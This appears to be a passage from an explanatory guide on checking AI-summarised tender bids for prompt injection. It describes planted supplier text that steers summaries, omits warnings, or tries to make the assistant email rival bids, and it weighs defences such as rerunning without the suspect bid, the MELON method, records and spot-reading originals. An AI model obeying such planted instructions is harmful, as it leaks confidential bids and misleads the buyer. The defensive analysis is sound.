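**Links to sources** are quick to use and good for exposing invented facts, but they only help if the reader opens them. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that links can support what a summary says about a chosen product without explaining why the assistant passed over another. A supplier can also write passages for the assistant to quote. Showing the original passages instead of a paraphrase prevents invented wording, but the model still chooses which passages to show. In Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' example of a medicine leaflet chatbot, every displayed sentence could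 be genuine while a warning is missing.

A second run without the suspect bid tests whether its text influenced how the AI treated the others. If the other eleven bids change order, it may have affected them. The company should repeat both versions several times and check that the change doesn't simply come from a scoring formula that uses the lowest price. The test doesn't show whether the suspect bid deserved its own score, and it can only be used once someone suspects a bid.

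Wen and colleagues describe a defence called MELON, which automates a related test by rerunning an agent with the user's request hidden. If the agent still tries to take similar actions, instructions in the document are probably causing them. This could reveal the attempt to email the rival bids, but not a slanted summary that involves no unusual action.

**Records** are needed to repeat a run or find out what went wrong, though they don't prevent an injection. The company needs to keep the original file and the extracted text, as it would for a disputed hiring decision, and also the extracted fields and the model's name. These records contain confidential bids. They also contain the planted instructions, which an assistant could read again if it later searches the records.

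**Reading originals** is the only one of the four that reliably catches an omission, but it takes the most time. Random spot checks reduce the work. If the company checks a random 5% of its summaries, a single bad one has a 5% chance of discovery, but with 60 bad ones the chance of finding at least one is about 95%. Spot checks are therefore useful for discovering a widespread problem but offer little protection for any one contract.

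When awarding a single contract, the buyer can choose which proposals to read in full. A bidder gains from manipulation only if it wins, so the winning proposal is always worth reading in full. The runner-up is too, in case the assistant treated it unfairly. In the cleaning tender, that means reading two proposals instead of twelve. The buyer would find the cancellation fee, and could add up the price schedule and phone a former client about the 15 years.
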